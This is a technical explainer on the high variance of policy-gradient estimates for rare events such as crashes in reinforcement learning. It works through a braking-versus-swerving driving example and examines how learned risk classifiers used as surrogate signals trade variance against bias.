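# Surrogate training signals for rare-event gradients in reinforcement learning

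## Why rare events make policy gradients hard to estimate

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a driving simulator, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase its average reward. This works poorly when the most important outcome is rare. If a driving agent crashes once in ten thousand simulated trips, the other 9,999 trips provide almost no information about how to crash less. A common remedy is to replace the rare outcome in some part of training with a surrogate signal, which is a learned quantity such as a classifier's prediction that a situation is dangerous.

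*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) considers a computer network that loses a link and a robot rolled over by a gust of wind. The paper argues that ordinary algorithms would probably converge slowly, and with high variance, if such events occurred only at their natural rate. These events occur regardless of what the agent does. In many other failures that worry designers, the hazard comes from outside, but the agent's response determines how often it leads to failure. The probability of failure then depends on the agent's parameters, and training has to estimate that dependence.

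### The gradient of a small probability

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and its parameters $\theta$ are the network's weights. An *episode* is one complete run of the agent, and its *trajectory* $\tau$ is the record of its states and actions. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the parameters, estimated from sampled episodes. The *score* of an action is the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $\theta$, so it measures how a small change in the parameters would make the action more or less likely.

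Let $I(\tau)$ equal 1 if the rare event occurs in the episode and 0 otherwise. The event probability $p$ is the average of $I$ over all trajectories, each weighted by its probability $P_\theta(\tau)$. Since the derivative of any positive function equals the function times the derivative of its logarithm,

$$\nabla p = \sum_\tau I(\tau)\,P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\,I \cdot S\,],$$

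where $S$ is the sum of the scores of all the actions in the episode. The last step works because $P_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out. An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient without a model of the environment: run episodes, add up the scores in each, multiply by 1 or 0, and take the average. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which dates from 1992.

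Every episode without the event contributes exactly zero to that average, so the same quantity can also take this form:

$$\nabla p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}[\,S \mid \text{event}\,].$$

The gradient is the event probability $p$ times the mean summed score in the episodes where the event occurs, so only a fraction $p$ of the data is informative.

The cost in episodes follows in a few lines. Take a single parameter, and let $m$ be the mean of $S$ given the event and $v$ the mean of $S^2$ given the event. One episode's estimate has mean $pm$ and variance $pv - p^2m^2$. Averaging $N$ episodes divides the variance by $N$, so a relative standard error of $\delta$ (a standard error equal to $\delta$ times the gradient itself) requires

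$$N = \frac{1}{\delta^2}\left(\frac{v}{p\,m^2} - 1\right).$$

For small $p$ this grows as $1/p$, because the algorithm has to run long enough to collect roughly $v/(m^2\delta^2)$ events, however rare they are.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same scaling by a different argument, for language models that seldom solve a task. It defines a signal-to-noise ratio as the size of the mean gradient along any chosen direction, divided by the root mean square of the single-sample estimate. If only a rare event of probability $p$ earns reward, this ratio is at most $\sqrt{p}$, and even getting the sign of the gradient right takes on the order of $1/p$ samples.

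Even measuring a small probability $p$ takes many runs. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) gives the relative error of plain sampling as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a single run. When $p$ is tiny, the most likely estimate from a modest sample is zero.

### A running example

Suppose a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, arises in 1 in 1,000 episodes. The agent then brakes with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and otherwise swerves, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Currently $\theta = 0$, so the agent brakes half the time. It crashes with probability 0.02 after braking and 0.18 after swerving.

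The crash probability is $p = 0.001 \times (0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.18) = 0.0001$. The score is $+0.5$ for braking and $-0.5$ for swerving. Nine in ten crashes follow a swerve, so the mean score given a crash is $0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.4$, and the gradient is $0.0001 \times (-0.4) = -0.00004$. The negative sign is correct because raising $\theta$ makes braking more likely, which lowers the crash probability.

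Here $v = 0.25$ and $m^2 = 0.16$, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 1.56 million episodes, in which the agent crashes about 156 times. All of these episodes are needed to estimate the gradient for one parameter, while a human observer would learn the same lesson from the first dozen crashes.

Real policies make many choices per episode, and most of these depend on the same parameters. Suppose $\theta$ also governs 100 harmless choices in every episode, such as which of two equally good lanes to take, each independent of the others and each with probability 0.5. These choices have no effect on crashing, and their scores average to zero. Their scores still enter the sum $S$ in every crash episode, because the estimator cannot distinguish which of the 101 choices mattered. The mean square $v$ rises from 0.25 to 25.25 while $m$ stays the same, so the estimate now requires about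 158 million episodes.

| What to estimate within 10% | Episodes | Crashes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Crash probability itself | 1.0 million | 100 |
| Gradient, one choice | 1.56 million | 156 |
| Gradient, plus 100 harmless choices | 158 million | 15,800 |

The example involves two separate problems, rarity and credit assignment (working out which action caused the outcome), and their effects multiply. A surrogate signal might reduce either one.

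The textbook way to reduce variance is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from the outcome before multiplying by the scores. A constant baseline keeps the average estimate correct, but it helps little here because the outcome is almost always zero and so is already nearly centred. The best constant baseline reduces the variance by a tenth when there is only one choice, and by about 0.01% when the harmless choices are added.

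A bad estimate may also go undetected. In a batch of 1,000 episodes from the example, the chance of no crash is about 90%. The estimated gradient and its measured variance are then both exactly zero, which makes the estimate look perfectly certain. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for a different estimator, which differentiates through the simulator. When very large gradients occur with small probability, a finite sample tends to miss them, and the measured variance falls far below the true variance. Any method that uses measured variance to decide how much to rely on an estimate can therefore rely too much on a bad one. In the example, the measured variance is most misleading when there are the fewest crash data.

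### The curse of rarity

In the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) gave this problem its name. They argued that what engineers loosely call the long-tail challenge is a lack of information, because the events of interest are so improbable that most of the available data contain little about them. They also argued that as these events get rarer, the policy gradient has larger variance and a smaller signal-to-noise ratio. They distinguished this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which also affects driving and in which data become sparse because the space of possible situations is so large. Human drivers, they note, average about one fatality per $10^8$ miles.

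The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), adds a comparison with ordinary imbalanced data. Standard techniques for training on unequal classes handle ratios up to about 1,000 to 1, but safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to 1.

In the same article, Liu and Feng state that the variance of the gradient estimate can grow "exponentially" with rarity, and *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) repeats the word. Rarity there is $r = -\log_{10}$ of the event's share of the data, so exponential growth in $r$ means growth in proportion to one over the share, which is the $1/p$ derived above. This growth is best read as relative to the squared gradient. In the running example, the raw variance of a single-episode estimate is about $p/4$, which shrinks as hazards become rarer. The squared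 gradient shrinks faster, so the ratio of variance to squared gradient, which determines how many episodes are needed, grows.

The problem worsens as training succeeds, because a safer system produces fewer of the events it needs to learn from. In the running example, training the agent until it brakes 95% of the time lowers the crash probability from 0.0001 to 0.000028. In the single-choice case, a gradient estimate accurate to 10% then takes about 14 million episodes, nine times as many as at the start. Rarer crashes account for a factor of 3.6 in that increase, and the scores account for the remaining factor of about 2.5. The scores matter because about two in three crashes now follow braking, which the agent nearly always chooses, and the small positive scores from these crashes partly cancel the large negative ones from crashes after swerves.

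Training also needs a long sequence of gradients, and Lam and Meesena argue that this makes optimising against a rare event harder than estimating its probability. They study objectives that add an average cost to a weighted risk term. For both terms to matter at the best solution, the weight has to be of order $1/p$. In the running example the weight is about 10,000, so the risk term contributes nothing in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000 and a very large amount in the remaining one. If the average cost is travel time, every update between crashes moves the policy towards driving faster.

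The size of the gradient can also differ by orders of magnitude between risky and safe settings of the parameters, so no single step size suits both. Lam and Meesena illustrate this with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps along noisy gradients, applied to finding an extreme quantile of a normal distribution. When the method started from 0, on the risky side of the answer, it moved slowly with a step size of $10^{-5}$. With a step size of $10^{-4}$, it overshot the answer, reaching about 5.4, and returned very slowly. With larger steps, it diverged. All these runs used variance reduction. When started on the safe side, the method converged reliably with a well-tuned step size, but without variance reduction it needed batches 10,000 times larger for the same stability. This one-parameter problem with a known answer isolates the mechanism, but gives little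 idea of how often large neural policies run into it. The results suggest that training against a rare failure should begin from a policy that is already cautious.

### An experiment with rare opportunities

*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment that compares a policy-gradient method with a gradient-free one while varying rarity and little else. An agent meets one potential partner per time step and decides how much to invest in cooperation and whether to accept the partner's offer. With probability $p$, which here is per time step rather than per episode as above, the partner is willing in principle to cooperate; otherwise the reward is zero whatever the agent does. The episode ends with the first deal that both sides accept, so the agent does best to be choosy. The maximum attainable reward is 50.

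Ecoffet and colleagues compared PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that computes no gradient. They ran PPO with a small network and with a large one of about 134,000 parameters. CMA-ES draws a handful of candidate parameter settings at random around its current best guess, scores each by its total reward in an episode, and shifts the guess towards the better-scoring ones. They ran each method 24 independent times, for 200,000 episodes per run, at each of four values of $p$.

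With a willing partner at every step, the three methods had similar median scores of 47.6 for CMA-ES, 47.0 for large PPO and 45.6 for small PPO. At $p = 0.1$, the average scores were 46.2, 35.7 and 24.9, respectively. The PPO agents had become less demanding, and many of the small ones accepted any partner. Ecoffet and colleagues concluded that gradient information becomes scarce when events are rare, but that rarity does not affect direct search. *Policy search with rare significant events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2022) is a later journal version with the same design.

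The first conclusion fits the derivation above. The second may partly reflect how much information each algorithm received per update. The experiment lengthened episodes as partners became rarer, up to a maximum of $100/p$ steps, so that a full episode always offered about 100 real opportunities. CMA-ES scores whole episodes, so it received about as much information per evaluation at $p = 0.1$ as at $p = 1$. PPO updated on batches of 4,000 time steps, which held a tenth as many opportunities at $p = 0.1$. However, Ecoffet and colleagues report that changing the batch size made little difference in their parameter search, so this may not fully explain the result.

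An event with a probability of 1 in 10 is hardly rare by the standards of safety work, and here the rare event was a chance of reward. I would not expect the invariance to carry over to rare failures like the one in the running example, because direct search also needs episodes that contain the failure. CMA-ES compared 14 candidates at a time on one episode each. If one episode in 10,000 ended in a crash, all 14 would finish without a crash 99.9% of the time, and the ranking would then contain no information about safety.

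### Rare failures and rare successes

Much of the recent work on rare events in reinforcement learning concerns successes, mostly language models attempting problems they can seldom solve. The variance formula is the same for rare successes and rare failures, but the training dynamics differ. A rare success reinforces the behaviour that led to it, so successes become more frequent and the problem eases as training continues. When the rare event is a failure, each improvement in the policy leaves fewer failures to learn from. However, a success may never occur. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish rare events, which eventually occur, from sparse rewards, which depend on the policy and which it may never reach.

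*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that got stuck at the start of training. The model was learning to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of issues from public code repositories. After a series of fixes had made the run stable, about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward at step 146 was no higher than at step 16. The training algorithm sampled several attempts at each problem and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. When every attempt in a group fails, every difference is zero and so is the update. Song and colleagues calculate that the probability that a group produces no update is at least $q^N + (1-q)^N$ for $N$ attempts with success rate $q$. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, that is 92%.

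*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) shows that an update can make a rare correct solution even less likely when the group contains some successes. At practical group sizes, the group can miss the rare solution but include a common one, which the update then reinforces.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective to the expected *logarithm* of the probability of beating a randomly drawn reward threshold. It reports its largest gains where high-reward samples were rare or where training was drawn to a common but inferior behaviour. For a yes/no reward, the reason is that the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, the mean score given success, which lacks the small factor $p$ in the formula above. Each success therefore gets a large weight, but the rescaling by itself produces no additional successes and does not change the relative error of the basic estimator.

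Methods built for one case can be wrong for the other. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) treats rare failures as noise to suppress. These failures are rare because the current policy would hardly ever choose the actions behind them, which entered the training data from some other source. The paper proves that a filter based only on an action's probability cannot suppress such failures without also suppressing rare successes, so it also uses the sign of the advantage (whether the outcome was better or worse than expected). That is sensible when the aim is to find good answers. In the running example, however, once the agent brakes 95% of the time, a crash after a swerve is a bad outcome of an improbable action, so such a filter would presumably down-weight the samples that still push towards more braking.

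### Four uses of a learned label

At the original policy, a million episodes of the running example contain about 1,000 hazards, of which 100 end in a crash and 900 are near misses. The hazard is a *critical state*, meaning that the choice of action there noticeably changes the probability of the event. Critical states are ten times as common as crashes here, so a model that recognises them, or that predicts the probability of a crash from the situation, has more examples to learn from than the crashes alone. Such an *event classifier* can be used in training in four ways. Its predicted probability can replace the outcome, so that a near miss after a swerve counts as bad even though no crash happened. It can select which episodes or moments enter the gradient, which removes the noise from harmless choices. It can make the simulator produce more hazards, with importance sampling (reweighting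 the episodes so that averages still refer to the original distribution) to correct for the change. Or it can change the agent's behaviour directly by penalising or blocking actions with high predicted risk.

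## Replacing the rare outcome with a predicted risk

In the running example, 18 in 100 swerves at the hazard end in a crash, and only chance determines which ones. The raw estimator scores a crash as 1 and no crash as 0, and most of its variance comes from this chance. A *risk critic* is an event classifier that takes a state and an action and returns the probability of the event later in the episode. An exact risk critic gives each of these swerves a value of 0.18, which the training algorithm can use in place of the outcome.

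### Why the substitution is valid

The gradient of the event probability is the average of $I \cdot S$, the outcome times the summed scores. Take the score from a single step $t$, written $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for policy $\pi$, state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and sort the episodes into groups that share the same state and action at that step. Every episode in a group has the same score there, and only the outcome differs. Averaging the outcomes within each group first therefore leaves the overall average unchanged. Summed over all steps, this gives

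$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad Q(s,a) = \Pr(\text{event} \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

This is the policy gradient theorem for a reward of 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define their classifier's output as the same quantity and call it criticality in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*.

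The classifier's input must include everything on which the policy bases its choice, because otherwise the episodes in a group no longer share a score. $Q$ must also be the risk under the current policy, since the agent's later actions affect whether the event occurs. Bai and colleagues fine-tune their classifier towards the largest predicted risk among the possible next actions. This estimates the risk for an agent that goes on to choose the most dangerous option, which may suit a warning system but is the wrong quantity for this formula.

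The substitution also reduces the variance of each step's term. Replacing a random quantity with its average within each group removes the variation inside the groups and keeps the variation between them. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation. Terms from different steps are correlated, so the variance of their sum is not guaranteed to fall.

With the exact risks of 0.02 and 0.18, and counting only the hazard step, an estimate accurate to 10% takes about 256,000 episodes instead of 1.56 million. Those episodes contain about 256 hazards, and the number that end in a crash does not affect the estimate.

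### Subtracting the risk of the situation

The estimate still has some avoidable noise because it depends on how often the agent happened to brake. A hazard where the agent brakes contributes $0.02 \times 0.5 = +0.01$, and one where it swerves contributes $0.18 \times (-0.5) = -0.09$. Subtracting the mean risk in that state, 0.10, removes this noise because both actions then contribute $-0.04$. The only remaining uncertainty is how many hazards arise, and the number of episodes needed falls to about 100,000.

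Any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the baseline multiplies the derivative of the sum of the action probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1.

Subtracting the mean also keeps harmless choices from contributing to the gradient, because the difference from the mean is zero when both actions carry the same risk. The version of the example with 100 harmless choices therefore also needs 100,000 episodes, down from 158 million.

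A more cautious design keeps the real outcome and uses the predicted risk only as the baseline. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) do this in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, where they train a policy to steer a simulator towards failures and subtract a learned estimate of the failure probability in the current state. Errors in this baseline increase the variance of the gradient estimate but add no bias. In the running example, even the exact baseline reduces the number of episodes needed by only a tenth, to 1.41 million, which is no better than the best constant baseline. The saving is small because the randomness in whether each episode ends in a crash remains in the gradient estimate.

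### When a learned critic adds no bias

A real critic returns an approximation $\hat Q$. The bias it causes is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\hat Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

which is the critic's error weighted by the score. *Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (2026) derives a continuous-time version and points out that an exact critic is sufficient for an unbiased gradient but not necessary. An error that is the same for every action in a state, for example, acts like a baseline and does no harm.

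According to *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Sutton and colleagues identified in 1999 a class of imperfect critics that cause no bias. Such a critic must be *compatible* with the policy, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the policy's scores plus, optionally, any function of the state. Its weights must also minimise the mean squared error over the situations that the policy visits. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) repeats the short proof. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the weights is zero. For a compatible critic, that derivative is proportional to the score-weighted error above, so the bias is zero too.

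Such a critic can be wrong everywhere. Suppose half the hazards in the running example arise by day, with crash risks of 0 after braking and 0.10 after swerving, and half by night, with risks of 0.04 and 0.26. The averages are still 0.02 and 0.18. A critic that ignores the time of day and predicts those averages is wrong in all four cases. It overstates the difference in risk between the actions by 0.06 by day and understates it by 0.06 at night. If one parameter governs braking at all hours, the two errors cancel and the gradient is exact. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) proves more generally that when a policy treats groups of states alike, a least-squares critic that groups them the same way causes no gradient error. If the policy has separate parameters for day and night, the same critic gives a biased gradient for both parameters.

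The result also covers objectives that combine reward and safety. *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) trains one critic for reward and another for risk, and shows that their weighted difference gives an unbiased gradient if each critic is compatible and minimises its own error.

Few practical systems meet these conditions. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* calls compatibility stringent and hard to satisfy beyond linear critics. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026), which studies training from stored data, proves that a related mismatch between critic and policy vanishes when the policy has a separate parameter for every state-action pair, or when the policy's log-probabilities and the critic are linear in matching features. Neither case covers a neural policy with a separately trained neural classifier.

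Theory for general critics gives upper bounds instead. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) bounds the critic's contribution to the bias by the largest possible score times the critic's root mean square error, with extra factors for its multi-agent setting. This kind of bound is very loose for rare events. In the running example, using it to guarantee a bias below 10% of the gradient would require the predicted risks at the hazard to be accurate to about 0.00025, when it is enough for the gap between the two predictions to be accurate to 0.016. The bound is loose because it must cover the worst way a given average error could be distributed, and when the true gradient is tiny, almost any average error could produce a bias larger than the gradient.

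### Accurate classifiers with bad gradients

The gradient at the hazard depends only on the gap between the predicted risks of braking and swerving. The table below compares four classifiers that all correctly predict zero risk when no hazard arises. Accuracy is the share of episodes in which the classifier is right about whether a crash is more likely than not. AUC, a standard score for classifiers of rare events, is the probability that a randomly chosen crash gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe episode, with ties counting half.

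| Predicted risk: brake / swerve | Accuracy | AUC | Share of true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 / 0.18 (exact) | 99.99% | 0.9997 | 100% |
| 0.05 / 0.15 | 99.99% | 0.9997 | 62.5% |
| 0.10 / 0.10 | 99.99% | 0.9995 | 0% |
| 0.11 / 0.09 | 99.99% | 0.9993 | −12.5% |

The classifier that predicts 0.10 for both actions recognises every hazard and is perfectly calibrated, since one in ten hazards ends in a crash, but it gives the policy no learning signal at that step. The classifier in the last row trains the agent to swerve. Its average prediction at hazards is also 0.10, so it would pass a calibration check that pools its two predictions in one bin.

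The 62.5% classifier gets the direction right, so if safety were the only objective, training would just be slower. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* proves, for a smooth concave objective, that updates still improve the policy on average as long as the bias is small compared with the true gradient. The bias does harm when safety competes with reward. Suppose a crash reduces reward by 1,000 units, and braking earns 120 units less than swerving because of the delay. Braking lowers the crash risk by 0.16, which is worth 160 units, so the agent should brake. The classifier predicts a reduction of 0.10, worth 100 units, so the policy learns to swerve. Multiplying the crash penalty by 1.6 would correct this, but only if the designers knew the factor and it were the same in every state.

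Calibration does not rule out this shrinkage either. Suppose the classifier identifies the action from a faulty sensor that reports the wrong one in 3 of every 16 cases. The true crash rate is 0.05 after a reported brake and 0.15 after a reported swerve, so a classifier that predicts these values is perfectly calibrated. Its predictions give only 39% of the true gradient. Papers on rare-event classifiers usually report accuracy, AUC, calibration or, as Bai and colleagues do, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of events that raise an alarm). None of these metrics measures the difference in risk between two actions in the same state.

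### Measured critics

Recent experiments have checked this gap by comparing a critic's predictions with many simulated continuations from the same point. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO to act as a broker in a trading game whose optimal strategy is known. In their baseline setup, the critic explained 93% of the variance in returns. At 120 test states, they compared trading rates 10 units above and 10 units below the policy's choice. The critic assigned the higher value to the better rate in 51.7% of cases. Among the 71 pairs where the simulations showed a clear difference, it did so in 49.3%.

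The two figures are compatible because nearly all the variation in returns is between states. A single action lasts for one step in 5,000, so a critic can predict returns well without any information about the action's effect. Wong and Campajola suggest that the poor ranking contributed to the policy's weak performance, but another of their tests leaves this uncertain. They added a reward term, built from the game's exact solution, that on average penalised each action by its squared distance from the optimum, and performance still did not reliably improve.

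Language models provide a closer analogue of a risk critic, because the reward for a maths problem is 1 or 0, so the critic predicts a probability of success. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's critic identified the best next step at close to chance level for most of training. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the critic correctly predicted if the probability of success would rise or fall between two points in a solution. The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, a false claim by the model cut its chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose slightly.

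Event classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss designed for probabilities, while PPO's critic uses squared error. The choice of loss does not appear to matter here. With the policy held fixed, Wang and colleagues measured 50.5% sign accuracy with squared error and 50.7% with cross-entropy. Their own critic, which sums a contribution from each token to get the log-odds of success, reached 52.7%. Full training with this critic raised average maths scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. These gains are large for a two-point rise in sign accuracy, which suggests that sign accuracy misses much of what matters in a critic, or that some of the improvement has another cause.

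Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation for these flat predictions. Standard training gives every step of a response the same label $R$, the final outcome. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within a response. As PPO training progressed, the critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the true probabilities would still minimise the loss, so the penalty matters only when data or model flexibility is limited.

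Li and colleagues then trained the critic on three or four well-spaced positions per response, which raised the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 37.6% to 45.6%. Using three randomly placed positions limits the penalty just as much but gave only 36.6%, so the spacing seems to matter more than the penalty. Neighbouring positions share almost all their text, so training on all of them repeats nearly the same update.

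How much harm such errors do depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. PPO evaluates an action using a blend of the final outcome and the changes in the critic's predictions along the way, weighted by a parameter $\lambda$. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline and, as they note, its errors do not bias the expected gradient. Wong and Campajola used $\lambda = 0.99$, so a reward 500 steps ahead has a weight below 1%, and the critic's predictions replace nearly everything beyond that. At the other extreme, a risk critic replaces the outcome completely, and all of its score-weighted error becomes bias. None of these experiments involved rare failures, which would give the critic even fewer positive examples.

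### When a biased surrogate is still better

A biased estimate with low variance can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one with high variance. Take the classifier that predicts 0.05 and 0.15 as given, with the mean risk of 0.10 subtracted. Its bias is $0.375 \times 0.00004 = 0.000015$. One episode's estimate has a variance of about $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the raw estimate. The mean squared errors over $N$ episodes are equal when

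$$N = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raw}} - \sigma^2_{\text{surrogate}}}{\text{bias}^2} \approx \frac{2.44 \times 10^{-5}}{2.25 \times 10^{-10}} \approx 108{,}000.$$

The surrogate has lower error than the raw estimate until the batch reaches about 108,000 episodes, after which the raw estimate is more accurate. This break-even batch contains about 11 crashes. If hazards were ten times rarer, it would grow to 1.08 million episodes but still contain about 11 crashes, so the number of observed crashes is a better guide to which estimate to use than the number of episodes. At the original hazard rate, the break-even for a classifier that delivers 90% of the true gradient is about 1.48 million episodes, or 148 crashes.

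The comparison makes the surrogate look better than it is in some respects. At the break-even, both estimates are typically off by 38%, so neither is good. Below about 15,600 episodes, even the classifier that predicts 0.10 for both actions has a smaller typical error than the raw estimate, but only because the raw estimate is so noisy that an estimate of zero is closer to the truth. Training also takes many gradient steps. Noise partly averages out across them, while the bias of an unchanged classifier keeps pushing in the same direction. The number of episodes to compare with the break-even is therefore closer to the total collected while the classifier stays the same than to the size of one batch.

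### Where the information comes from

The calculation above ignores the data needed to train the classifier. Suppose instead that the designers have only the episodes from which they want to estimate the gradient. They count the crashes after braking and after swerving, divide each count by the number of times the agent took that action, and use the two frequencies as predicted risks. Substituting these risks for the outcomes gives the same gradient estimate as the raw outcomes, because each frequency times its number of cases equals the number of crashes.

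The same happens with any compatible critic fitted by least squares to the outcomes of the same episodes. The condition that removes the critic's bias makes its score-weighted errors on those episodes sum to zero, so its predictions give the same gradient as the outcomes. Subtracting the mean risk reduces the number of episodes needed to about 1.41 million, the same as using the baseline without a risk critic.

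An unbiased correction does not avoid this limit. A control variate computes the gradient from the classifier's predictions, then adds the score-weighted difference between the real outcomes and those predictions. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any classifier, but in the running example it still needs 1.41 million episodes, even when the predicted risks are exact, because the correction adds back the random variation in which episodes crash. A reduction as large as the drop to 100,000 episodes is possible only if the classifier contains information that the current episodes lack and the designers trust it enough to leave out the correction.

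Earlier training can supply that information. Suppose the designers have 10 million logged episodes from previous versions of the agent that also braked half the time. If they fit the risks to those logs, they need new data only to estimate how often hazards occur, and about 115,000 new episodes are enough for a gradient accurate to 10%. This works in the example because nothing the agent does after braking or swerving affects whether it crashes. In longer tasks, an action's risk depends on how the agent acts afterward, so risks fitted to an old policy's logs may be wrong for the current policy.

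A classifier can also reduce the number of episodes needed by generalising across states. Suppose cyclists cause a similar hazard in 1 of 10,000 episodes, with the same crash risks as pedestrians, and a separate parameter governs the agent's response to them. Fitting the cyclist risks separately takes about 14 million episodes. A classifier that treats the two hazards alike needs about 2.2 million, because it learns mostly from the pedestrian crashes. If swerving around a cyclist is actually safer than swerving around a pedestrian, that classifier gives a biased gradient for cyclists, and the data will contain too few cyclist crashes to show the bias clearly.

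A classifier can also use the order of events within an episode. Temporal difference learning does this by requiring the predicted risk in a state to equal the average predicted risk in the states that follow it. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove for small, fully enumerated problems that the variance of its estimates is, in the long run, no higher than that of averaging outcomes directly. One reason it can be lower is that the method pools data from episodes that start differently but pass through the same state. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, show that the reduction can be very large or zero, depending on how much pooling the problem allows. They find that the method can be especially good at estimating the *difference* in value between two states, which is the quantity a policy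 gradient needs. When two lane choices soon lead to the same situation, the method treats everything after that point as common to both.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, compare temporal difference learning with averaging outcomes. In the systems they study, the data needed for averaging grows exponentially with the number of states $n$. Under their assumptions, the data needed for temporal difference learning grows no faster than $n^3$. One assumption is that the data include enough starts from every state. When they instead drew starting states from the system's natural long-run distribution, the error of temporal difference learning grew exponentially, and with 80 states it usually failed to produce an estimate.

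To see why coverage matters, suppose a failure takes four successive mishaps, each with probability 0.1, so that it occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes. With ordinary episodes, estimating the four probabilities separately and multiplying them takes as much data as counting complete failures, because only 1 episode in 1,000 reaches the fourth stage. Either method needs about a million episodes for an estimate accurate to 10%. If short runs can start at every stage, 3,600 runs per stage are enough, or 14,400 in total.

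Near misses help in a similar way only if their labels record more than whether a crash occurred. In the running example, the fitted risks already use all 900 near misses per million episodes, counted as cases without a crash. If the labels also recorded how close the car came to the pedestrian, we could detect the difference between braking and swerving from far fewer hazards, provided that closeness tracks crash risk equally well for both actions.

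A simulator that can start directly at the hazard removes most of the waiting. About 1,300 simulated hazards, split evenly between the two actions, are enough to estimate the difference between their risks to within 10%. The designers still need ordinary driving to estimate how often the hazard arises. If they overestimate that frequency by a factor of two, the safety gradient doubles relative to the reward.

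## How the event classifier is trained

To build the event classifier, designers have to decide which situations count as positive examples and what number the classifier should predict for each situation. They also have to keep a million safe examples from outweighing a hundred crashes. These choices affect the predicted difference in risk between braking and swerving, which the policy gradient uses.

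### What the label marks

The most direct label is 1 for every step of an episode that later ends in the event, and 0 for every other step. This matches the definition of $Q$, but most of the positive examples are uninformative. Suppose episodes in the running example last 1,000 steps, hazards can arise at any point, and a crash comes 20 steps after the agent brakes or swerves. A million episodes then contain about 50,000 steps that precede a crash, nearly all of them before the pedestrian appears, when nothing distinguishes the episode from a safe one.

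A horizon narrows the label, so that a step is positive only if the event occurs within the next $H$ steps, as in Bai and colleagues' definition. With $H = 20$, the same data contain about 2,000 positive steps, all after the pedestrian appears. With $H = 10$, no crash comes within the horizon of the step at which the agent brakes or swerves, so that step is always labeled 0 and the classifier cannot learn to tell the two actions apart. The horizon therefore has to be at least as long as the delay between a decision and its consequence, and designers may not know that delay.

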